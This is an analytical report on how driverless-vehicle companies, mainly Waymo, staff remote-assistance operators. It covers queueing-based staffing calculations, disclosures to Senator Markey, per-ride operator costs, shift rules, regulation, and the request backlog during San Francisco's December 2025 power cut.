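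These savings are real only if the cars have solved their problems. If a car withdraws a request and sends it again two minutes later, the work has only been delayed. Withdrawals also tend to remove the easy cases, so the average handling time may rise. Because withdrawals shorten the queue, the recorded wait can look acceptable even at a badly understaffed centre. The company would need to check what happened to each car after it withdrew its request.

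### When operators hold different certificates

An operator may be trained or licensed for only one city, one kind of vehicle or one kind of help. If five of the ten operators can help only cars in one city and the other five only cars in another, the company in effect has two centres of five, even if everyone sits in the same room, and the mean wait is again 45 seconds.

Rare skills require disproportionately many operators. Suppose 5% of requests need a special certificate, an offered load of 0.42. One certified operator who handles only these requests gives a mean wait of 43 seconds. A second cuts the wait to 3 seconds, but each is then busy only 21% of the time. They could also take ordinary requests, but both might then be occupied when a special request arrives. Gans and colleagues describe a large call centre that ran at only about 80% utilisation at its busiest, probably because specialists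 were not allowed to take regular calls.

Skills-based routing is deciding which operator should take which request. *Scheduling a multi class queue with many exponential servers* calls it the most important and difficult problem in running a call centre after staffing, and says it also makes staffing much harder. Training a few operators for both kinds of work recovers part of the benefit of a single pool, but Erlang C cannot be used to calculate how much, because it assumes all operators are identical.

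### What happens when urgent requests go first

Suppose a fifth of the requests are urgent, for instance because a car has stopped on a railway crossing. Operators finish their current request and then take any urgent request before the others. All requests still take one minute on average, and no car withdraws its request.

| Operators | Mean wait, urgent | Mean wait, others | Mean wait, all |
|---|---|---|---|
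| 10 | 4 s | 21 s | 18 s |
| 9 | 6 s | 84 s | 68 s |
| 8 | 9 s | grows without limit | grows without limit |

With nine or ten operators, the priority rule leaves the average wait over all requests exactly the same, because all the time it saves urgent cars is added to the waits of other cars. This can still be well worth doing, since a minute's wait on a railway crossing is far more dangerous than a minute's wait in a car park.

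If some kinds of request take less time than others, helping the quick ones first lowers the average wait. The cμ rule gives this same order when a minute of waiting is equally harmful for every request. But the operators' total work stays the same unless earlier help prevents further trouble.

The centre with eight operators cannot keep up with demand, however it ranks requests. The operators can handle 480 requests an hour and receive 500, so the queue grows by 20 cars an hour and reaches 160 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Urgent requests still get an answer in about nine seconds, so a manager who watched only those would miss the backlog.

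## Waymo and six other driverless-vehicle companies: how requests are answered and what they cost

Few outsiders knew how many operators a real driverless fleet employs until February 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Executives of May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also sent letters. All seven declined to say how often their vehicles need help, but Waymo gave enough figures to work out how many vehicles each operator covers and roughly what the operators add to the cost of a ride.

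### From an ambiguous scene to an answer

According to Waymo's letter, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, a car can send a request whenever more context might be useful, even if its software is confident enough to proceed. For example, it might send one when it has to find a way round a lorry blocking most of a street. The system then picks a free operator, certified for that kind of request, from a common pool. The operator studies the scene, answers a question or suggests a path, and returns to the pool.

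The car remains in control throughout. Its software checks each suggestion against current conditions and can reject it or wait. In one example from Waymo, a cyclist was about to ride into the suggested route, so the car waited until the road was clear before taking it.

The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", very little of which is transmission. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip to an operator abroad takes about 0.2 seconds longer. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, it has far more time to change during those seconds than during the extra transmission.

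Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an operator answers. This shortens the queue, as in the staffing calculation with withdrawn requests, but it may not save operators' time in proportion. Suppose cars withdraw 80 of 100 requests after an operator has looked at each scene for five seconds, and operators answer the other 20 in 20 seconds each. The withdrawn requests then take 400 seconds, as much as the answered ones, so counting only the answered requests would miss half of the operators' work.

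The operators in the pool are not interchangeable. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, while others require a path around an obstacle. The Event Response Team, made up of the most experienced operators and working only in the United States, handles collisions, police officers and towing. Restricting some requests to certified operators reduces the benefit of a large pool, as in the staffing calculation.

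The Event Response Team also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a team member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles until it is out of the way. By February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

### Forty-three vehicles per operator

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the letter, reports that about 70 operators are on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. About half the operators work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

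With 70 operators on duty for 3,000 vehicles, there are about 43 vehicles per operator. Keeping 70 operators on duty around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 operator-hours a week. The fleet provides 34 rides and drives 340 miles per operator-hour. Each ride therefore takes about 1.8 minutes of paid operator time, including the time operators spend waiting for requests.

The figure of 43 includes cars that are parked or charging. If a car averages 15 mph while driving, four million miles take about 267,000 hours, so about 1,590 cars are on the road at an average moment, or 23 per operator. The figure also counts only operators on duty. If each works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs at least 294 people to keep 70 on duty, or one for every ten vehicles, before allowing for holidays, sickness and training.

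A commentary posted by Human Progress argues from the ratio of operators to vehicles that Waymo's system handles the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The ratio is too low for people to be driving the cars remotely, since each vehicle would get an average of 1.4 minutes of help an hour even if all 70 operators were busy every minute. But the cars could still ask for help often, because 1.4 minutes is enough for eight requests of ten seconds each.

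### What operators add to the cost of a ride

The cost of operators per ride is

operators on duty × hourly cost of an operator × 168 / rides per week.

Waymo's letter gives no wages, so the hourly costs in this table are assumptions:

| Average hourly cost of an operator | Cost per week | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $117,600 | $0.29 |
| $20 | $235,200 | $0.59 |
| $30 | $352,800 | $0.88 |
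| $40 | $470,400 | $1.18 |

The average would be $20 an hour if an operator cost $30 in the United States and $10 in the Philippines, with equal numbers on duty. Moving all the work to the United States would add 29 cents to the cost of a ride. Doubling the staff in both countries, to shorten waits or prepare for emergencies, would add 59 cents.

The cost per ride covers only the remote operators, like a vendor's ratio of robots to crew chiefs. It leaves out supervisors, training, offices and the fees of the outside firms that supply the overseas operators. It also leaves out rider support, mechanics, cleaners and the people who fetch a car that cannot continue. Waymo describes its remote operators as a relatively small portion of the staff who support the fleet.

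Operators' wages are also small compared with the business's losses. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. If Waymo had tripled its operators by then, to 210 on duty, and each cost $30 an hour, the total would have been about $14 million that quarter, less than 1% of the division's loss.

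### A newer count from California

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports a recall of more than 3,800 of its vehicles. Waymo has probably added operators too, so dividing later ride figures by 70 would overstate each operator's productivity.

The companies declined to say how often their cars need help, but more recent data from California partly fills this gap. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff helped stopped Waymo cars in the state 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. At 15 mph, a car would have such a stop about every 14 hours. Goodall's estimate for the whole United States was based on one request every 397 hours, which is 29 times less often.

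The count depends on what qualifies as a stop. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, defines a stoppage event as one in which the car has stopped, cannot proceed without outside help, and stays stopped for a minimum time. That minimum is 30 seconds for fleet-level reports and two minutes for reports of individual incidents. It is unclear which minimum Hubbard's total uses. Either way, the total would exclude requests that an operator answers in ten seconds and requests from moving cars.

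The total may also include stops in which the car would have moved off by itself. Waymo (2026) argues in a regulatory filing that nobody can be certain help was necessary at every stop unless an expert reviews each one. The total could therefore be higher or lower than the number of times cars needed a person.

Even so, it suggests how the operators spend their time. If the whole fleet stopped at California's rate while driving four million miles a week, operators would handle about 116 stops an hour. Each stop would have to take 36 minutes to keep 70 operators fully occupied, but Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. Most of the operators' time must therefore go to other requests, to longer jobs such as collisions, or to waiting. This comparison combines California's rate from the summer with worldwide figures from February, but that mismatch can't explain so large a gap.

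The California data also shows why cost per ride can rise while the cars' reliability stays the same. From the second quarter to the third, stops per 1,000 miles stayed at 4.9. But Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles and gave 3% fewer rides, because they drove more miles without passengers, so stops per ride rose by about 22%. Helping an empty car takes an operator as long as helping one with passengers, and the company has to recover the cost from the rides it sells.

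Waymo says that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile over time. The flat rate of stops between two quarters is not evidence for or against this, because the count may leave out most requests.

### Looking for trouble before the request

Waymo's operators see a car only after it sends a request, when it may be too late to keep the car from stopping. *FleetAgent* instead examines which vehicles are likely to need an operator, so that operators could attend to them early.

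The stops to be predicted are rare, occurring 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or in about one mile in 200. If software raised an alert before 80% of these stops and in 1% of the other miles, it would produce about four useful alerts and ten false ones per 1,000 miles, so 72% of the operators' early looks would be wasted. The early looks could still be worthwhile if each took five seconds and the useful ones prevented long blockages. If an operator needed a minute to understand each scene, they could take more time than the stops they prevented.

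Early alerts also compete for operators' time with cars that are already waiting, and the restless bandit method would usually put the waiting cars first. Prediction is therefore most useful when operators have time to spare, or when it covers problems that would be much harder to fix later, such as a car about to enter a blocked street.

### What the other companies allow

Several companies later gave Markey's staff additional figures, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The table combines them with the letters:

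| Company | What an operator can do | Location of operators | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
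| Tesla | Give advice, nudge the car, drive it slowly | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Give advice; prompt a stopped car at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Give advice | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Tesla is the only one of the seven to describe remote driving as part of its service. Its operators normally give advice, change a destination or nudge the car a short distance. If everything else has failed, an operator can take direct control. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when the operator takes over, and cannot exceed 10 mph afterwards.

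Tesla describes this in its letter as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field worker. If a field worker needs 20 minutes to arrive and an operator can clear the lane in two, the lane reopens 18 minutes sooner. But a mistake or a video delay matters more when the operator is driving the car than when they are only giving it advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office knows of no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

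Zoox says it tracks its operators' utilisation in real time. When they have too much work, it can call in more operators, transfer requests to another centre or offer fewer vehicles to customers. In the invented fleet of 1,000 cars from the staffing calculation, losing two of the twelve operators raises the mean wait from 3 seconds to 18, and taking 200 cars out of service brings it back to 3. A company that cannot find two more operators at short notice can therefore keep waits short by temporarily withdrawing a fifth of its fleet. This works better for a gradual shortage than for a sudden one, because a car with a passenger has to finish its trip first.

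Motional reports the clearest change in what its operators are asked to do. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. Better lane changing and obstacle avoidance have since reduced that share to about 6%.

Obstacle requests can fall as a share of all requests without the operators' workload falling. Suppose Motional's cars once made 100 requests over a certain distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at 10, the total has dropped to about 11, with less than one about obstacles. If the total stayed at 100, obstacle requests fell to 6 but the others rose to 94. Motional's percentages fit both cases. The remaining requests may also be harder, since the software has learned to handle the common ones. Motional measures how long its operators take to connect and to resolve a request, but its letter gives no figures for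 either.

If no operator responds to an Aurora truck, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. A slow answer is less dangerous if the truck can get off the road, but a stopped truck still delivers its load late. May Mobility's operators approve or suggest choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Nuro gives little detail beyond saying that its system can override an operator's input and that a vehicle comes to a safe state if it loses its connection.

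Motional also sends field staff when remote advice is not enough. As with the HELP robots, the number of people needed on site depends on how many problems an operator cannot solve remotely, and none of the letters includes a count of those problems.

### Shifts, breaks and fatigue

Four of the companies describe their operators' hours:

| Company | Working hours | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
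| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | Usually 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Waymo | Shifts such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. | Operators can log out when tired |

Aurora's operators work twelve-hour shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. They average 42 hours a week, so four people can cover one position around the clock. The long shifts require fewer handovers but keep operators at work for much longer than at May Mobility. Aurora trains operators to manage fatigue and lets them report it or take time off without punishment.

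May Mobility has the most detailed break rules. Its operators spend 80 minutes of an 8-hour-15-minute day on breaks, so the company needs about 12 people on site to keep 10 working. Before each shift, operators answer questions about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work.

Waymo's system lets tired operators leave the pool immediately and reassigns their work. This is easy to accommodate in a large pool, but in the ten-operator centre from the staffing calculation, one long break would more than triple the mean wait. A small company that wants its operators to take breaks freely has to employ someone to cover for them.

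The companies also try to keep operators attentive. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks web browsing at workstations. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Motional, Nuro and Zoox don't give shift lengths. Zoox says operators take regular breaks, and Nuro says it has a fatigue programme, but neither statement is specific enough to compare with the table.

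None of the companies reports utilisation, which would help show how tiring these hours are. An operator who handles a ten-second request every five minutes may struggle to stay alert, while one who handles them without a pause may be exhausted after an hour. A rule about breaks doesn't account for this difference. Waymo does say that its wellness programme assesses cognitive overload and that its system is designed to keep interactions short.

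One drawback of short interactions is that the operator hasn't seen what led up to each scene. The driver of an ordinary car knows that a lorry has just pulled over, but an operator may need to work this out from the images. Cummings and Mitchell's calculation for drones suggests that such gaps in awareness can greatly reduce how many vehicles one person can handle. Waymo measures its operators on both correctness and handling time, so it at least doesn't reward speed alone.

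### The case for keeping request rates secret

Markey's office found that every company refused to disclose how often operators intervene. It also found that only Waymo uses operators overseas, that only Waymo has a substantial share of operators without a US driver's licence, and that network delays vary between companies. Its findings also cast doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore wrong advice.

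According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the Republican congressman Buddy Carter also raised concerns about remote staff. Waymo replies that its operators in the Philippines hold local licences, have clean driving records, speak good English and are trained in American road rules. Markey's office considers this no substitute for a US licence. The letters contain no comparison of error rates between operators in the Philippines and those in the US, which would be the most direct way to settle the matter.

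The companies give several reasons for keeping their request rates secret. Waymo argues that the figures would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors, including foreign ones. Tesla calls the withheld information trade secrets. Nuro warns that disclosing details of its operations could create security weaknesses. May Mobility argues that the numbers change quickly and that companies measure them differently, so comparing them could mislead people.

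May Mobility's argument is the strongest of these. A Waymo car may send a request to check whether a passenger has left a bag behind, and withdraw another request before anyone reads it. If one company counted both and another counted only answered requests about driving, the first company's vehicles would appear less capable. But this problem calls for a common definition, and California has already written one for stoppages. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data too, although in January 2026 it voluntarily released the number of stoppages during a power cut in San Francisco.

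The argument about competitors also has some merit, because a detailed breakdown by city and type of request would show where a company's software is weak. A single quarterly total would reveal much less. The California figures are totals of this kind, so outsiders can use them to estimate how often vehicles receive help, but not to learn which situations cause it.

Waymo's position on operator-to-vehicle ratios is harder to follow, because its letter lists them as confidential but also gives the number of operators on duty and the number of vehicles, from which anyone can calculate the ratio. The letter does not show how the ratio changes during the day or how many requests each operator handles. A regulator would need both to judge whether staffing is adequate.

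For staffing, the most useful disclosure would combine the request rate, the average handling time and the share of requests that wait longer than a set limit. The request rate alone could mislead, because a car that sends many precautionary requests may be safer than one that sends few. It could also mislead for the robot arms whose requests fell after retraining.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

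All seven companies say their vehicles will not carry out unsafe advice. Markey's office questions this because of an incident that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. According to the office, the board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an operator.

Markey's office asks whether the operator had a US licence, whether a network delay had made the images out of date, and why the car followed the advice. The third question concerns the design of remote assistance in general. A car can refuse a path with a cyclist in it because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But software requests help interpreting a scene because its own interpretation is uncertain, so the car may have nothing reliable to check an operator's wrong interpretation against. The ability to refuse advice therefore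 protects better against collisions than against mistakes about what a sign or signal requires.

Waiting for a second opinion could help with a few high-risk questions. If each operator were wrong once in 1,000 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million. But they would see the same images and might misread them in the same way. The second answer would also double the operator time for those questions and keep the car waiting longer. These drawbacks are minor when the question is about a school bus, because the car can stay where it is until the bus leaves.

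Occasional mistakes are also hard to find by checking random samples. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a supervisor who reviews 100 random answers has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. Reviewing requests that involve school buses, emergency vehicles or railway crossings would be a better use of the supervisor's time.

When companies find a mistake, they mostly retrain the operator. Waymo withdraws the operator's certificate at once and requires further training before they return to live work. Tesla takes operators off duty for coaching if an audit reveals a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation and dismisses operators whose mistakes are severe or persistent. Motional says that its remote help has never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss.

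Retraining helps if the operator did not know the rule, but it does little if the stop sign was hard to see on the screen or the question was badly worded, because the next operator would face the same difficulty. Aurora says its investigations of human error can also lead to changes in its tools and procedures.

### Legal limits on operators and vehicles

According to the commentary posted by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles because of concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement. Under the old rule, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles would need 1,000 operators on duty, 14 times as many as Waymo had. At $20 an hour and with Waymo's number of rides, these operators would add $8.40 to the cost of each ride instead of $0.59.

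A fixed ratio of operators to vehicles is easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Two fleets with the same ratio can have very different waits if one sends ten times as many requests per vehicle. A fixed ratio also weakens the incentive to improve the vehicles, since a company that halves its request rate must still employ the same number of operators. A limit on waiting times would let a company with better vehicles employ fewer operators, but regulators would need data that companies now withhold to enforce it.

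Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that operate vehicles without a driver and leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. Neither law specifies how many vehicles one person may supervise.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Zoox is a partial exception because its federal exemption expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements.

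California regulates the operators more directly. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approved new rules on 28 April 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists new standards for remote operations personnel among the changes.

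According to a California Legislature bill analysis, companies whose vehicles have no human operator on board have also had to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials since 1 July 2026. Each vehicle needs a two-way voice link so that officials nearby can speak to a remote human operator. Officials start these calls rather than the cars, and a firefighter whose way is blocked cannot wait in an ordinary queue. A company therefore has to keep some operators available for these calls, even when its cars are sending more requests than the other operators can answer.

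## When every vehicle asks at once: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless cars began to stop at junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explained that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes also request confirmation from an operator that it is safe to go. That evening the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of those waiting for an answer stood still in streets that were already jammed.

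### From noon to half past eight

The table combines Waymo's later filing to the state regulator, the city's reply in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces them.

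| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Traffic signals start to fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reaching the burning substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
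| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same street |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |
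| 8:24 | Mawakana texts that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the requests surged. Its managers later told a city hearing that they had not cancelled trips at once because they wanted riders to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The electricity company's forecasts of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

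Suspending service did not end the trouble, because cars heading to a depot or parking place still had to cross dark junctions. Mawakana wrote that the locations had cleared before 7 p.m., but the city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

### What Waymo disclosed

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppage events under the regulator's two-minute definition. That is about two stops per car, though some reports of the hearing gave the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that not all of the stops happened at dark signals and that some were ordinary traffic delays.

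After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, 62 according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. If each had lasted only the two-minute minimum, they would total 53 hours, but the true total must be higher.

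Waymo also hasn't disclosed how many requests its operators received or how many operators were on duty. About 70 were on duty worldwide two months later. If each of the 829 cars had sent one request, and each answer had taken a full minute, 70 operators with nothing else to do would have finished in 12 minutes, so one request per car can't explain a problem that lasted for hours. The cars probably sent more requests as they reached other dark junctions, and the jams probably caused further requests. Many operators may also have been busy with other cities or not certified to handle these requests.

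Lost connections may also have played a part. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo's filing gives the backlog as the cause and does not mention lost connections. Extra operators could not have helped any cars that lost contact.

### The effect on the city

San Francisco identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed some incidents because its staff put their normal duties ahead of keeping records. It also documented at least four cases in which emergency workers moved a car, whereas Waymo knew of two.

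The worst communication failure was on the telephone. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the time, dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

The power cut only partly excuses the hotline's performance. In June 2025, dispatchers called it five times in one afternoon and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. The number of calls in December was also small. If 31 calls had come at random over five hours and each had taken five minutes to handle, three people assigned only to the hotline would have answered about 98% of them immediately. The real calls probably came closer together, but a few extra people would still have made a large difference.

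### Why a normal staffing calculation fails

Erlang C assumes independent requests, but during a power cut the same dark signals cause hundreds of them.

Take the ten operators from the staffing calculation, who each handle one request a minute while everyday requests arrive at 8.33 a minute. Erlang C puts the chance of finding 300 cars in their queue at about one in 10²⁴. Then a power cut produces 300 extra requests at once. The operators can handle ten a minute, but 8.33 of those only keep up with new everyday requests. The backlog shrinks by 1.67 a minute and takes 180 minutes to clear:

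clearing time = extra requests / (operators' capacity − rate of everyday requests).

If everyday requests stop, for instance because the company takes its other cars off the road, all ten operators work on the backlog and clear it in 30 minutes. The cars' total waiting time falls from 450 hours to 75.

A lasting disturbance, like the one in San Francisco, is worse. If the power cut instead adds ten requests a minute for an hour, the queue grows by 8.33 a minute and reaches 500. The ten operators need another five hours to clear it after the extra requests stop.

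Large, efficient pools are more exposed to this problem than small ones. The square-root rule gave 12 operators for 1,000 cars and only 94 for 10,000, but a power cut affects every car in the area, so the number of extra requests grows in proportion to the fleet. The 12 operators would clear 300 extra requests in 82 minutes, but the 94 would need 281 minutes to clear 3,000.

### The batch-arrival model

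Daw and colleagues analysed staffing for requests that arrive in batches, but in their system each batch comes from a single car. When the car is unsure what to do, it simulates many possible futures and sends each one to a different operator, so that it has an answer ready for whichever future occurs. One request thus creates perhaps hundreds of tasks.

Their model treats the queue like a reservoir that fills suddenly when it rains and then drains. Let n be the typical batch size, x the number of open tasks divided by n, and c the number of operators divided by n. Each batch makes x jump. Between batches, if handling times are exponential, x falls at the rate

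μ × (the smaller of x and c),

where μ is the number of tasks one operator completes per minute. When x is above c, every operator is busy and the backlog falls steadily, as in the example of the 300 requests. Below c, some operators are idle and the rest finish their tasks.

A company chooses the lowest c that x exceeds no more than, say, 0.1% of the time. For large batches, this c depends on how often batches arrive and how long tasks take, but not on n. The number of operators is c × n, so doubling the batch size doubles the staff. Doubling the frequency of batches requires less than twice the staff. The Los Angeles area has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis, but its c is only 1.8 times as high (21.5 compared with 11.7).

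A company that sets staffing by the number of tasks and ignores how they arrive will therefore employ too few people. With an offered load of 8.33 and unlimited operators, the number of busy operators has a standard deviation of 2.9 if tasks arrive singly. If tasks arrive in batches of 100, the average is the same but the standard deviation rises to 20.5.

Daw and colleagues applied the model to a fleet of city taxis that each drive 70,000 miles a year. They assumed that requests arrive in batches of 100, 250 or 500, that each task takes one minute, and that taxis make one request per 5,205 miles. A fleet of 1,000 taxis needed at most 1,000 operators for batches of 500. Since staffing is proportional to batch size, 500 operators would be enough for batches of 250, and 200 for batches of 100.

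These numbers are very high for the amount of work. If the evening shift lasts 12 hours, the 1,000 taxis send about two requests an hour, and batches of 500 keep an average of 16 operators busy. Almost all the other operators are needed only for the few minutes after a batch arrives. A company might accept this if the operators had other work they could drop at once, but probably not if it had to pay them to wait.

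The model's proportional rule still applies to a power cut, because a burst twice as large needs twice the spare capacity to clear in the same time. But the model does not predict what a power cut will do. It assumes that batches arrive independently and at a known rate, whereas a city may go years between major power cuts, and one dark junction leads to another.

### 147,000 cars and 19,072 operators

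Goodall considers a more extreme case in the 2024 paper on emergency lockdowns. In a future where all cars drive themselves and passengers cannot take over, a government could stop traffic across a city by jamming wireless signals, closing roads on digital maps or putting out traffic cones. The passengers might then all want a remote driver.

Americans drive about 101 billion hours a year, which puts roughly 12 million vehicles on the road at an average moment, 147,000 of them in Boston. The whole country would have 19,072 operators, based on Goodall's earlier calculation for everyday requests. Even if all of them came to work and helped only Boston, each would have almost eight cars to help.

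That comparison overstates the available staff, because the 19,072 work in shifts and, on average, only about a quarter are on duty at once. Each person on duty would then have 31 cars. At the original calculation's five minutes per car, they would need about two and a half hours. If someone had to spend 30 minutes driving each car home, they would need over 15 hours.

More staff might not help in a lockdown. Goodall points out that operators or their employers may refuse to defy the restrictions, and that jamming would cut the connection operators need.

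### Five ways to handle a burst, and their risks

**Reserve staff.** To clear the 300 extra requests in ten minutes, the invented centre would need 39 operators instead of ten. At $30 an hour, the other 29 would cost about $7.6 million a year, almost all for time spent waiting. Keeping people on call is much cheaper. If 30 of them logged in after half an hour, 250 requests would be left, and they would help the ten regular operators clear them in eight more minutes. But they might be out of practice, and a disaster could also cut off their homes or offices. A Waymo manager told the city hearing that the company can increase its number of operators when demand rises, but another manager could not say how many it had added for emergencies.

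William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that letting cars proceed without confirmation would have prevented the jams. Waymo has moved in this direction and can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests. If this removed nine requests in ten, the hypothetical burst would shrink from 300 requests to 30 and clear in 18 minutes.

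Dropping the confirmations is risky because some of them may have been useful. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If an operator's check prevents one dangerous crossing in 1,000, dropping it would allow seven on such a day. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. Because the cars share their software, they may all make the same mistake.

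If the 300 requests come from 20 junctions, an operator could answer once for each junction and clear the backlog in 12 minutes. This works for facts that the cars share, such as a dead signal. Whether a pedestrian is stepping out still has to be checked for each car, and a wrong shared answer would affect every car that received it. Some jams also have to be cleared in the right order. Stanford CIS notes that Waymo's cars were blocking one another, and that it may be hard to decide which to free first when each car is helped separately.

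**Withdrawing cars early** reduces everyday requests and keeps more cars from reaching dark junctions. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so it can act sooner. Five days after the power cut, it paused service in San Francisco when forecasters warned of flooding and further power cuts, according to Slashdot. A company that reacts to every warning will often strand riders unnecessarily. Sending all the cars back at once can also create a new jam, and one video from 20 December showed stopped Waymo cars crowding the street outside a depot. Waymo says it told cars to park first and then brought them back in waves.

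A car parked at the kerb can wait an hour for an answer without blocking anyone, so parking makes the wait much less harmful, though it doesn't shorten the queue. But a car already halfway through a junction may be unable to reach the kerb, and hundreds of cars may not find space. San Francisco officials also worry about an earthquake, when fires and broken roads could turn an ordinary street into an evacuation route, and a car that had parked there safely might then be in the way.

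SFCTA reports that Waymo has also introduced a form of triage. In the invented centre, one of the ten operators becomes free every six seconds on average, so a top-priority car would get help almost at once even with 300 others waiting. But a stopped car may not detect an ambulance behind it, and on 20 December the dispatchers who had that information were on hold.

### What regulators have required since

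KQED reports that the emergency telephone line California has required since July 2026 must connect first responders with a human operator within 30 seconds. At the hearing in March, city officials also asked Waymo to have its software directly receive the fire department's warnings to avoid an area. The city had sent two such warnings about the Grant Avenue fire before a Waymo car blocked the crew. Waymo's representative would not commit to the change at the hearing.

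The state regulator, the CPUC, asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August approved a large expansion of its service area. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records an objection from San Diego's transit agency that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but the regulator's staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review.

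San Francisco has asked the state to go further and require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with the city, and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. In September, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) proposed new rules on exemptions, permits, service areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It did not cover emergency planning, but the proceeding remains open.
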